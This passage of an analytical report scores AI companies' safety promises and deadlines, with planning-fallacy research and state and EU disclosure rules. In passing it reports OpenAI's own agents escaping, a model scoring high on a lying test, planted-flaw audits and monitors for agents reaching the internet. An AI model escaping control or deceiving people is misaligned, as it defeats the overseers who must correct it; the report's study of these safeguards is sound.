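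Five sources said the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Altman, who soon returned. But another said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. If that source is right, OpenAI never provided the resources that its four-year estimate presumably depended on.

### The end of the team

In December 2023, the team published a paper on experiments in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one. The weaker model stood in for humans trying to control a superintelligence. The work addressed the first step of the plan, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

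Sutskever and Leike left in the same week of May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team's work into its broader research. Kahn's sources thought that without Sutskever, nobody on the team had enough influence to get it computing power. Fortune (2024) named eight others who had left OpenAI by August, including the co-founder John Schulman.

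OpenAI presented the change as a better way to organise the work. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reports that the company wanted the researchers inside its main research arm instead of "cloistered". He thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Closer contact with the people who train models could make alignment research more useful. But a separate team can complain publicly that it is short of chips, as Leike did. Once its members are spread across a research department, outsiders have no comparable way to tell how much effort is going into the goal.

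OpenAI's approach also changed. In their reply to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways of making far more powerful future models safe. This was not the programme OpenAI had announced ten months earlier, though it may be a sensible way to do safety research.

### What OpenAI has said since

OpenAI now describes alignment mainly as a condition for further progress and gives no date for achieving it. In September 2026, Altman wrote that alignment must stay ahead of capability gains. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that the company now writes a "safety case", an argument that the work is safe, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the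 future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

A condition like this is safer than a date if the company keeps to it, because late alignment work would hold back the models. But outsiders need a way to tell whether alignment is ahead of capability. For capability, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests, and it will publish its own progress. It would need a similarly clear measure of alignment to compare the two.

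OpenAI no longer presents the problem as one it can solve alone. It gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund that AISI set up for independent research, and wrote that no single organisation can ensure that very advanced AI is safe. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by the company's current chief scientist, calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

The best evidence about the 2027 date is OpenAI's September 2026 statement that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves). OpenAI also warned that alignment may not keep pace and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor.

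OpenAI's schedule for automated research also suggests that it will miss the target. The 2023 plan needed an automated alignment researcher well before July 2027, so that it had time to do most of the work. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says such a system could also work on alignment. On that schedule, the system could arrive eight months after the problem was supposed to be solved. An alignment researcher might be easier to build than a general one, and progress could speed up, but OpenAI is very unlikely to meet the original target.

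The goal is formally open until July 2027, and OpenAI has not said that it gave up the date. On 4 December 2026, 85% of the four years had passed. It would also be reasonable to call the goal retired, since the team is gone and the company describes its aims differently.

### Interpretability by 2027

In April 2025, Dario Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic aimed, similarly, to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He thought AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable to be totally ignorant of how they work.

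Elsewhere in the essay, he bet strongly that interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", able to diagnose even very advanced models, within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). This is compatible with the 2027 target, because detecting most problems is a lower standard, but the two dates are easy to confuse. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites the essay for a projection of 5–10 years. Using that figure to score the 2027 target would give Anthropic up to eight more years. "By 2027" is also ambiguous, since it could mean before the year begins or before it ends. The reading most favourable to Anthropic gives it until 31 December 2027.

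It's also unclear how anyone would measure "most model problems", because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems. Anthropic has tried to get around this by having a "red team" deliberately put a flaw into a model and several "blue teams" look for it. More than one blue team found the flaw, and some made good use of interpretability tools. OpenAI's 2023 plan to train misaligned models on purpose relied on the same idea.

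Repeating the exercise with many hidden flaws would give a detection rate, but even if the rate were high, interpretability might have contributed little to it. If teams with the tools found 45 of 50 flaws and teams without them found 40, the tools would have added five. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a post prompted by Amodei's essay, argues that interpretability is not a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, though its author once thought it was.

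Counting what researchers have found inside a model is easier, but it's a poor substitute. Anthropic had identified over 30 million features, patterns of activity that match recognisable concepts, in Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, so by his estimate the company had found about 3% at most. Finding a much larger share would still not show that researchers could spot a model that was lying.

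### The research intern

OpenAI also set long-range dates for its models' capabilities. In October 2025, Altman predicted an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and the more capable researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". If the deadline is taken as the end of September, the overrun ratio is about 0.93 for any start date in October.

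OpenAI used "intern" to mean a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. Its staff had come to rely on AI agents, which by mid-August were doing 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. But eWeek points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

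The success rates are more relevant, and they generally rose between January and July. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention, and those tasks are much shorter than the "few days" in the definition. An AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and the analysis left out tasks with an unclear result. If the omitted tasks were mostly failures, the published rates are too high.

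The goal may also have become easier. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, a summary of an interview with Pachocki, describes the planned intern as "autonomous" and able to do tasks of a few days independently. In September, OpenAI's definition required human direction. However, the earlier wording may be the journalist's, and human interns also work under direction, so OpenAI may not have reduced the scope. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, told The Information in July that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. That supports the company's claim, though he is not an independent judge.

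### Are capability dates kept better than safety dates?

| Goal | Kind | Time allowed | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve superintelligence alignment | Safety | 4 years | Open, team disbanded |
| Interpretability detects most problems | Safety | Up to 2 years and 8 months | Open |
| Automated research intern | Capability | About 11 months | Met, according to OpenAI |
| Automated AI researcher | Capability | About 2 years and 5 months | Open |

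The table has too few finished goals to show that companies keep their capability dates and neglect their safety dates. On the most generous reading, neither safety goal has come due. The only finished goal had the shortest deadline, and the company that set it also decided whether it had met it. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%. The refused requests for chips do suggest a reason companies might neglect safety dates, since safety research competes with products for the same computing power.

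The comparison also doesn't separate the kind of goal from its difficulty. OpenAI set the intern target when its models were already doing part of the job, but in 2023 it wrote that it had no solution for controlling superintelligence. Earlier cases show the opposite pattern. Anthropic finished its automated red-teaming, a safety project, 87 days early, while OpenAI twice postponed ChatGPT's adult mode, a product feature, and then shelved it.

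A fair test would need dozens of pairs of safety and capability goals, with each pair coming from the same company and having similar deadlines and equally clear criteria for completion. Some goals would be hard to classify. For example, an automated researcher that works on alignment would count as both.

### What to score before the deadline

OpenAI's four-year goal runs until July 2027, but the computing power and staff it gave the Superalignment team are an early sign of whether it will meet that goal. By the summer of 2024, there were credible reports that the team had received too little computing power and had lost both of its leaders. Adequate resources don't guarantee that research will succeed, but a project that lacks the resources its own plan called for is unlikely to finish on time.

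Intermediate results are harder to score because a long project can change direction for good reasons, and OpenAI had warned that its research priorities would evolve. Still, a scorer could have checked each year how far the company had got with training, validating and stress-testing its automated researcher. By the time the team ended, it had published experiments relevant to training, but OpenAI had not announced that it had completed any of the three steps.

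In 2023 OpenAI named two people as responsible for meeting the July 2027 date. Both have left, and the company does not appear to have named anyone to replace them. Other staff may be doing the same research, perhaps with more computing power than the original team had. But no one in particular has to explain in July 2027 whether OpenAI met the target, or ask for more time if it did not. Anthropic's interpretability goal is in a better position, because the chief executive who announced it still runs the company.

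## Why safety dates slip or hold

OpenAI gave itself 30 days to add parental controls and four years to align superintelligence. The table compares these and the other main promises by what each company had to do, who judged the result and what it gave up when time ran short.

| Promise | Time allowed | Completion test | Who judged | Outcome | What gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated red-teaming | 316 days | Find more than all bounty hunters combined | Anthropic | 87 days early | Chemical weapons filters, missing from the published results |
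| Anthropic: isolated environment, Phase 1 | 43 days | Inventory and cost analysis | Anthropic | 138 days late | The date |
| Anthropic: upholding Claude's Constitution | About 7 months | Several, some vague | Anthropic | Retired, met in part | Red-teaming and data checks |
| Anthropic: describing ASL-4 safeguards | Until its first ASL-3 model | None | Anthropic | Never done | The promise |
| Seoul signatories: safety frameworks | 265 days | Published thresholds and responses | METR, the Midas Project | 10 of 16 around the deadline | Content of several frameworks |
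| xAI: updated framework | 89 days | Publication | Anyone | 102 days late | The date |
| OpenAI: GPT-4o tests | About a week | None public | OpenAI | Done before launch | Testing time |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro model card | No date | Publication | Anyone | 22 days after release | Information at launch |
| OpenAI: parental controls | 30 days | Controls appear in settings | Anyone | 3 days early | A control over chat history |
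| OpenAI: adult mode | 77 days | Age check good enough, no figure given | OpenAI | Postponed twice, then shelved | The product |
| OpenAI: September training halt | No date | "Confident" in safeguards | OpenAI | Ended after 11 days | Training |
| Anthropic: pretraining delay | At least six weeks | Its own satisfaction | Anthropic | Open | Training |
| OpenAI: aligning superintelligence | 4 years | Convince outside researchers | Nobody yet | Open, team disbanded | Staff and computing power |

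Companies usually met dates set by a launch or summit, but with safety work that was rushed, late or incomplete. OpenAI's testers had a week for GPT-4o, Google published its model card after the release, and xAI's framework for the Paris summit had placeholders for thresholds. When no outside event set the date, as with Phase 1 and xAI's update, the date slipped. The main exceptions came in 2026, when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and shelved adult mode, and Anthropic postponed pretraining.

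The length of a deadline predicts little about whether it will be met. A 30-day promise was kept, promises of 43 and 89 days slipped, and a research project with a 316-day deadline finished early.

Nine safety goals with a firm calendar date have closed: seven from Anthropic's Roadmap, xAI's update and the parental controls. If doubtful cases are counted in Anthropic's favour, companies finished six on time and two late, and retired one. Because most of these goals are Anthropic's, any pattern in them may reflect that company more than safety work in general.

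### Optimism about one's own work

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. In the best-known test of it, *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students close to finishing their theses when they would submit them. Their best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5, an overrun ratio of 1.6. Only 29.7% met their own date, and fewer than half met even the date they gave assuming everything would go as badly as it could. The averages leave out four students who still had not finished two semesters later, so the real overrun was larger.

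Other experiments in the same paper suggest why. When students thought aloud while forecasting, 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the task and only 7% were about past experience. They blamed earlier delays on temporary circumstances, so they could believe the next task would be different. In one experiment, the bias disappeared when the researchers told students to connect their past experiences to the forecast.

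Publicly grading companies' forecasts may not be enough to make them less optimistic. Students who knew that researchers would check their forecasts were just as optimistic as other students. They felt 74% sure of meeting their dates for academic tasks, but met 37% of them.

Safety staff met six of the nine dates, but would have met about three if they forecast as badly as the thesis students. The Roadmap's median overrun ratio is 1.0. With only nine goals, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 30% to 93%, so the students' rate is only just outside it. A public target also differs from a best guess, because a company can add a margin or, as OpenAI did with parental controls, start work before it announces a date. xAI's update, which took twice the planned time, fits the planning fallacy better. The best test for the fallacy would be to collect the staff's private estimates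 on the day the company sets the public date. If those are also too early, the staff are honest but optimistic.

### What software projects show

Filters and monitoring systems are software, so software projects are a closer comparison than student theses. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen) covered ten surveys and found that 60–80% of projects exceeded their planned effort or schedule. The average overrun in cost and effort was probably 30–40%. A decade later, *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2014) put the average overrun at about 30% and found little improvement since the 1980s.

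Most of these figures measure money or labour, and there is less evidence about schedules. Only one survey in the review reported an average schedule overrun, which was 22% across 72 projects. None of the surveys used random samples, and managers may understate their own overruns.

In 1994 the Standish Group, a consultancy, reported that software projects had an average cost overrun of 189%, a figure that circulated for years. Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, found three comparable surveys with averages of 33% or 34%. They also found that Standish described its figure inconsistently, sometimes as a cost of 189% of the estimate, which would be an overrun of 89%. Standish had asked executives to "share failure stories" and refused to explain its method. One project that cost almost two and a half times its estimate was judged acceptable because it beat the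 supposed industry average. AI companies could use a bad benchmark for safety work to excuse late safeguards in the same way.

Averages also hide the worst cases. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, analysed 5,392 projects and found a "fat tail", meaning that extreme cost overruns are much more common than a bell curve would predict. Schedule overruns followed the same pattern in the projects for which they had data. They suggest that a fault in one component can cause problems in others that depend on it, and a computer simulation showed that this could produce such a tail. They also describe an earlier study in which 106 projects at one company took, on average, twice as long as estimated, and the worst overran by nearly 700%.

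The Roadmap looks a little like this, with most goals near their dates and Phase 1 at more than four times its planned length, though six goals are too few to establish the shape of a distribution. If safety work does have a fat tail, a regulator should worry more about the rare safeguard that arrives a year late than about the usual delay. ChatGPT's adult mode also shows how one component can delay another, since its launch depended on age prediction.

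### Optimism or misrepresentation

Bent Flyvbjerg, who led the IT study, thinks that many bad forecasts are strategic misrepresentation, the deliberate understating of costs or time to win approval. *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2013) examines 258 transport projects in 20 countries, nine in ten of which cost more than forecast. Honest mistakes should include overestimates as well as underestimates, and professionals should learn from them, but these forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg also found direct evidence of intent in interviews, including one with a British planner who said that "you will often as a planner know the real costs", but that high costs made national funding less likely.

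Kahneman and Dan Lovallo challenged the assumption that experts learn from their own and others' mistakes. The student experiments support their view, since people who explain away each delay can stay sincerely optimistic for years. Flyvbjerg objects that such experiments mostly involve simple tasks outside professional life. Honest estimates can also lead to one-sided errors. Suppose ten teams make honest estimates with random errors, and managers approve the project with the lowest one. That estimate is probably too low, so the project is likely to run over.

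In *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2021) describes how he and Kahneman later agreed that optimism and misrepresentation both play a role. Optimism should dominate when little is at stake, and misrepresentation when pressure to get a project approved is strong. But Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, criticized the methods and conclusions of the 2002 transport paper on which much of the argument rests.

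An AI company could benefit from promising an early safety date even if it isn't seeking anyone's approval. xAI's promise of a full framework within three months made its unfinished draft easier to accept at the summit. The companies that signed in Seoul and published nothing still got the good publicity. Neither case shows whether the staff believed the dates. Misrepresentation is a poor explanation for the Roadmap, because a company that deliberately set its dates too early would miss more of them.

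OpenAI's four-year alignment target is also a poor example, because the company wrote that success was not guaranteed. Its pledge of computing power is a better one, because a company can fail to solve a research problem despite its best efforts, but it decides how many chips a team gets. If the shares described by Fortune's sources are accurate, OpenAI chose the shortfall, though on the loosest reading it had not yet broken the pledge.

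An internal schedule with a later date than the public one would be the strongest evidence of misrepresentation. It would still need careful interpretation, because Anthropic hopes its public dates will push departments to cooperate, and a manager might set an ambitious date for that reason without meaning to mislead anyone. Another test is to remind planners how long similar work took. Honest optimists should then move their dates back, as the students did, while planners who already knew the realistic date would have no reason to.

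### Does a clear test help?

Someone with access to the work could check six of the nine goals with a yes-or-no test: starting the moonshots, writing the data-retention report, completing the Phase 1 inventory, beating the bounty hunters, launching parental controls and publishing xAI's update. Companies met four of these six on time (67%). The other three were the policy proposals, the output-verification prototype and the Constitution goal, and Anthropic met two of them on time (also 67%). If Anthropic started its moonshots one day late, the share for the first group falls to 50%.

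The two rates may be equal partly because a company can more easily declare a vague goal finished. Anthropic counted its prototype as a success after "broadly" achieving it, but nobody could have declared xAI's update finished in May 2025. An outside judge could test this by grading both groups of goals against their original wording, without knowing the companies' verdicts. If the vague goals did worse, generous grading would partly explain their 67% rate.

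Some safety work is also harder to show publicly. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House commitments, 11 of the 16 got zero for protecting model weights. Secrecy may explain some of the zeros, since publishing details of security defences is much riskier than publishing a red-teaming report.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes a case in which vague wording favoured the company. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns on such commitments. In February 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for hacking ability, and critics argued that its framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous. Under its reading, the safeguards were not late because they applied only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, which OpenAI said it had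 no robust way to test.

A precise limit makes a breach easier to see, but a company may still release a model that exceeds it. In August 2025, xAI set a limit of 50% on lying in the MASK test. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI's framework left room to argue about which models the limit covered, and the company argued that it did not apply to a coding model.

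### Research that nobody can schedule

Some work is hard to date because nobody knows how to do it yet, but that uncertainty doesn't explain very well which projects finished earliest or latest, or by how much. If it were the main cause of delays, some research projects would finish far ahead of their dates and others far behind. Optimism would make most of them late. Automated red-teaming, which Anthropic described as a research problem, finished 87 days early, while the Roadmap's worst delay was Phase 1, an inventory with a cost analysis.

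The average ratio of actual to planned time is a poor way to tell the two causes apart, because a project can finish at most 100% early but can be late without limit. For example, a project that is equally likely to take half or twice its planned time will meet its date half the time, but its average ratio is 1.25. The share of research goals that meet their dates is a better measure. If estimates are unbiased, this share should be about half, well above the thesis students' 30%.

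AI companies have closed too few research goals to calculate that share, and the closed ones are probably the easier ones. Superintelligence alignment and reliable interpretability are still open. The problem with ASL-4 was instead that Anthropic could not say what the finished work would look like.

Uncertainty about how hard a problem is convincingly excuses a missed date only if the project had the resources it was promised. OpenAI promised its alignment team 20% of its computing power over four years, but the team was short of chips and lasted less than a year, so its failure is weak evidence of how hard alignment is.

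### Pressure from outside

People seem more likely to meet outside deadlines than dates they predict themselves. In the 1994 experiments, 81% of students whose academic projects had an outside deadline met it, but only 39% finished by the date they had predicted. The deadlines were also easier to meet, because they were 12.9 days away on average and the predicted dates were 5.9. The outside deadline and the longer time could both help explain why xAI produced a draft for the summit, which it had 265 days to do, and then missed its own date, which it had 89 days to meet.

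Launch dates differ from other safety deadlines because the company also wants to release the product. Gallagher describes Google's release of an upgraded Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3, on 12 February 2026. It scored 84.6% on one reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said that its tests of the older model still applied, and later said that it had also run additional tests. A week after the Deep Think upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been using the new model all along. If so, the public used that model for seven days before its safety report appeared. Google's statement about additional tests suggests that it may have finished testing on time and only published the report late.

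Competition gives companies a reason to keep their launch dates. Jared Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, two researchers quoted by Gallagher, predicted in 2024 that companies would discard their scaling policies once these became inconvenient, because investors would not accept lower returns. Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause fits that prediction, but its pretraining delay and OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra don't, so competition doesn't always prevent delay.

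Lawsuits pushed OpenAI to deliver parental controls quickly and gave it a reason to hold back adult mode. Legal requirements can also get a document published on time without determining what it contains. Gallagher reports that Anthropic met the deadline set by California's SB 53 with a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published just before the law took effect. The framework was much thinner than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and attached no binding safeguards to its risk levels. Gallagher sees this as minimising commitments, though a company might also reasonably hesitate to turn voluntary ambitions into legal duties.

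Companies also have an opposite incentive to publish only easy dates, or none. xAI, for example, set no deadline for its next version after missing the first. But Anthropic published a research goal in which it had only moderate confidence. To measure this effect, someone would have to compare a company's on-time rate for public dates with its rate for all internal safety deadlines. A much higher public rate would suggest that the company announces the easy ones.

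### Moving staff to more urgent work

Phase 1 is the clearest case of a company choosing to be late, because Anthropic judged that its broad security upgrade mattered more. If that judgement was right, keeping the date would have made the company less safe. Escalation of commitment is the opposite mistake, in which managers keep putting resources into a project because they have already spent so much on it. Flyvbjerg lists it among the main biases in project management.

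Reprioritisation is also a convenient explanation. The students blamed their delays on outside circumstances, so a company's account of a delay is weak evidence of its cause. Anthropic's explanation is stronger than most because the company named the project that would benefit and published its reasons before the date passed. xAI gave no explanation. Anthropic's later statement that it neglected physical controls "in favor of other work" is harder to assess because the company did not name the work.

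Whether the Phase 1 decision was reasonable also depends on what else Anthropic could have done. It had already moved about 150 product engineers to security and other work in April. Moving a few more might have protected both security projects, although new staff take time to become useful and may lack the right skills. In its account, Anthropic compares only the two projects.

The benefit of delaying Phase 1 should become clear in July 2027, when the broad upgrade is due. If Anthropic finishes the upgrade on time, with clear improvements in the months after May 2026, the delay will look worthwhile. If the upgrade is also late, the more likely explanation is that the company took on more than its staff could do.

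### Forecasting from similar projects

A forecaster often doesn't need to know why dates slip. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes reference class forecasting, which predicts a project's outcome from the results of similar past projects. The forecaster works out how those results were distributed and places the new project in that distribution.

Kahneman's own experience shows why this is useful. He once worked on a school curriculum with a team whose members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert in curriculum design, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had not used this record in his own estimate. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

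The method also lets planners choose how much risk to accept. Planners had estimated that a tram line in Edinburgh would cost £320 million. Based on earlier projects, a budget of £357 million would have left a 50% risk of an overrun, and a budget of £400 million a 20% risk.

The same method can be applied to the nine safety goals, eight of which have an overrun ratio (0.72, 0.84, 0.90, 0.93, 1.00, 1.02, 2.1 and 4.2). For a new safeguard promised in 60 days, the median ratio gives an estimate of about 58 days. A planner who wants an 80% chance of allowing enough time has to use the seventh-lowest ratio, which gives about four months. If the retired Constitution goal counts as one that never finished, the planner has to use the eighth ratio, and the allowance doubles to more than eight months.

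The record of AI companies' safety dates is too small for reference-class forecasting. Companies began publishing these dates only recently, usually tie safety work to a release instead of a calendar date, and seldom reveal their original plans. Flyvbjerg's table of base rates, by contrast, covers 2,062 projects. A reference class should also contain similar work, and an internal report, a set of parental controls and a jailbreak-finding system have little in common. Flyvbjerg accepts that comparisons are harder for unfamiliar technologies and that past projects may not predict outcomes more extreme than their own.

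Flyvbjerg warns against uniqueness bias, the tendency to see one's own project as more unusual than it is. The warning applies to much AI safety work, which companies might say is too new for any comparison. A monitoring system for training runs, for example, is still a software project. Until there are more finished examples, the average schedule overruns from the two software studies, 22% and 100%, are a reasonable starting point. At those rates, work promised in 60 days would take roughly 73 to 120. The overruns give no useful estimate for aligning superintelligence, since nobody has finished a comparable project.

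## What companies would have to disclose for outsiders to check

Scoring the nine closed safety goals required searching change logs, press interviews and dated copies of old documents, because companies don't record their promises in a standard way. Most of that searching would be unnecessary if companies published a short entry for each piece of safety work. The main rules for advanced AI in California, New York, Illinois and the EU do not appear to require such entries.

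### A sample record

An outsider can calculate the slip and the overrun ratio from three dates. To judge whether those dates are meaningful, the outsider also needs the criteria for counting the work as finished, the company's stated probability of success, every revision and scope change, and the name of whoever confirmed the result. This invented entry includes all of these details.

| Item | Invented entry |
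|---|---|
| Safeguard | Monitoring system that flags AI agents trying to reach the internet during training |
| Date of promise | 2 March |
| Target date | 30 June |
| Completion test | Runs in all three datacentres and flags at least 95 of 100 planted attempts within 30 minutes |
| Stated probability | 70% by 30 June, 90% by 31 August |
| Revision and reason | 1 June: new target of 15 August (80%), because the logging software fails in the third datacentre |
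| Scope change and reason | 20 July: third datacentre gets its own later date, so that the other two can start |
| Actual date | 22 August in two datacentres (96 of 100, first try), 10 November in the third |
| Confirmed by | Outside assessor with access to the logs, paid by the company, on 4 September and 20 November |

The company allowed 120 days. It finished the work in two datacentres 53 days late, an overrun ratio of 1.44, and in all three 133 days late, a ratio of 2.11. Without the line on the scope change, readers would see only the 1.44. The change also affects the score for the company's forecast of a 90% chance of finishing by 31 August. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.01 if two datacentres count as success and 0.81 if all three were needed. A scorer should use the original scope.

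The number of tries matters because a system can pass a test by luck. If the pass mark is 95 out of 100 attempts caught, a system that really catches 93% of attempts would pass about 29% of the time. With four tries, its chance of passing at least once would be about 75%.

Anthropic's Roadmap and its change log already include most of these items. The Roadmap lacks numerical probabilities and outside confirmation, and some of its criteria for completion are vague. Work without a calendar date needs a slightly different entry, which would give the test plan for a release, or the start date and the condition for restarting for a pause.

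Outsiders can use such information even when they distrust the company. In October 2025, OpenAI signed an agreement with California's attorney general that required its nonprofit foundation to add a director from outside the for-profit company's board within a year. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* is critical of OpenAI's governance and called the appointment "the bare minimum", but it acknowledged that OpenAI had met the requirement by appointing Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, 48 days early (an overrun ratio of 0.87). The critics and the company could agree on the date because the agreement was public and anyone could see whether the foundation had a new director.

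### What the state laws require

California's law, SB 53, applies most of its duties to developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and earn over $500 million a year. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires these developers to publish a framework that covers ten topics, including risk thresholds, mitigations, the security of unreleased model weights and the use of outside assessors. None of the ten is a schedule for building safeguards. Developers must also publish a report with each new model, but the only date it has to include is the release date.

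SB 53 may even discourage companies from setting dates. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Missing a date written in the framework could therefore break the law, while a date on another web page is only a voluntary promise. Anthropic puts its dated goals in its Roadmap and uses a separate document to comply with SB 53. A cautious lawyer would probably have recommended this arrangement, whatever Anthropic's reasons for it.

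SB 53 still places some limits on voluntary dates. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements, in any setting, about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company could therefore be in breach if it announced that a safeguard was finished when it wasn't, and possibly if it announced a date it knew it would miss. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which protects companies that were honestly too optimistic. A private schedule with a later date than the public one would be strong evidence against a company.

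California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets in writing, so the office can calculate how late each one is. But the summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the annual report that the office must produce from 2027 covers safety incidents, not late summaries.

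Late amendments to the bill replaced public disclosure of the assessments of internal use with confidential summaries and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, borrows much of this. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) list what a company's report on a new model must contain, and again the only date is the release date. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes the same summaries of risk from internal use, due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The original bill would have required large developers to hire outside auditors and report to the attorney general every year, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE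 Act)* notes that the final law left out the audits. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a section on rulemaking, so the state might be able to require dates without passing a new law.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits and the duty to have a framework both start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

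An auditor can check a date only if the company has written one down. If a framework promises "appropriate safeguards" without a deadline, the auditor can confirm that the safeguards exist but not whether they are late. A yearly audit could also miss that a safeguard due in February was finished in November, unless the auditor checked the completion date. Requiring each company to give its auditor entries like the sample would solve both problems.

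### What the EU code requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to requiring a forecast, but it covers only when models will reach the next tier of risk, not when the matching safeguards will be ready. Regulators most need to know the gap between those two dates. For example, if a company expects a model to reach the top tier for hacking in March and the safeguards for that tier to be ready in June, the model would lack those safeguards for three months.

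OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework for SB 53 and the public summary of its framework for the EU code. It contains no target date for any safeguard and no estimate of when a model will reach the next tier, though the full version for EU regulators may include such estimates. OpenAI promises a remediation plan if it finds that it has not followed the code, but sets no deadline for writing or completing the plan.

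The document does say that OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. But release dates can move, as GPT-6.1 Astra's did. If a company skips an update because a new model is about to replace the old one, and then holds back the new model, the public is left with an outdated report on the model it is still using. The simplest remedy would be to make the update due as soon as the planned release date is missed.

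Templates could improve companies' disclosures faster than laws could. METR (2025) published a public-domain example framework, based mainly on the EU code, with placeholder sections for companies to fill in. A table of planned safeguards and their target dates would be a small addition to such a template.

### The complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project, an outside group, tried to hold OpenAI to its own published rules. It accused the company of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year, as Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*.

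OpenAI's governance framework, published in May, covers four categories of risk: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It sets out three risk tiers for every category except manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to an article by the Midas Project, it did not publish a tier in any category for any of them. If the tiers were due at release, those for the preview were at least 76 days late when the article appeared.

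OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the governance framework explains how those practices meet legal requirements. The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control, a risk that had become prominent that summer after OpenAI's own agents escaped.

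OpenAI's promise to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" gives it some room to omit them. The missing rating for manipulation is easy to defend because the framework defines no tiers for it. The missing hacking rating may matter little, because OpenAI had rated Astra "Critical" and the description of the top hacking tier is similar enough that a reader could guess the result.

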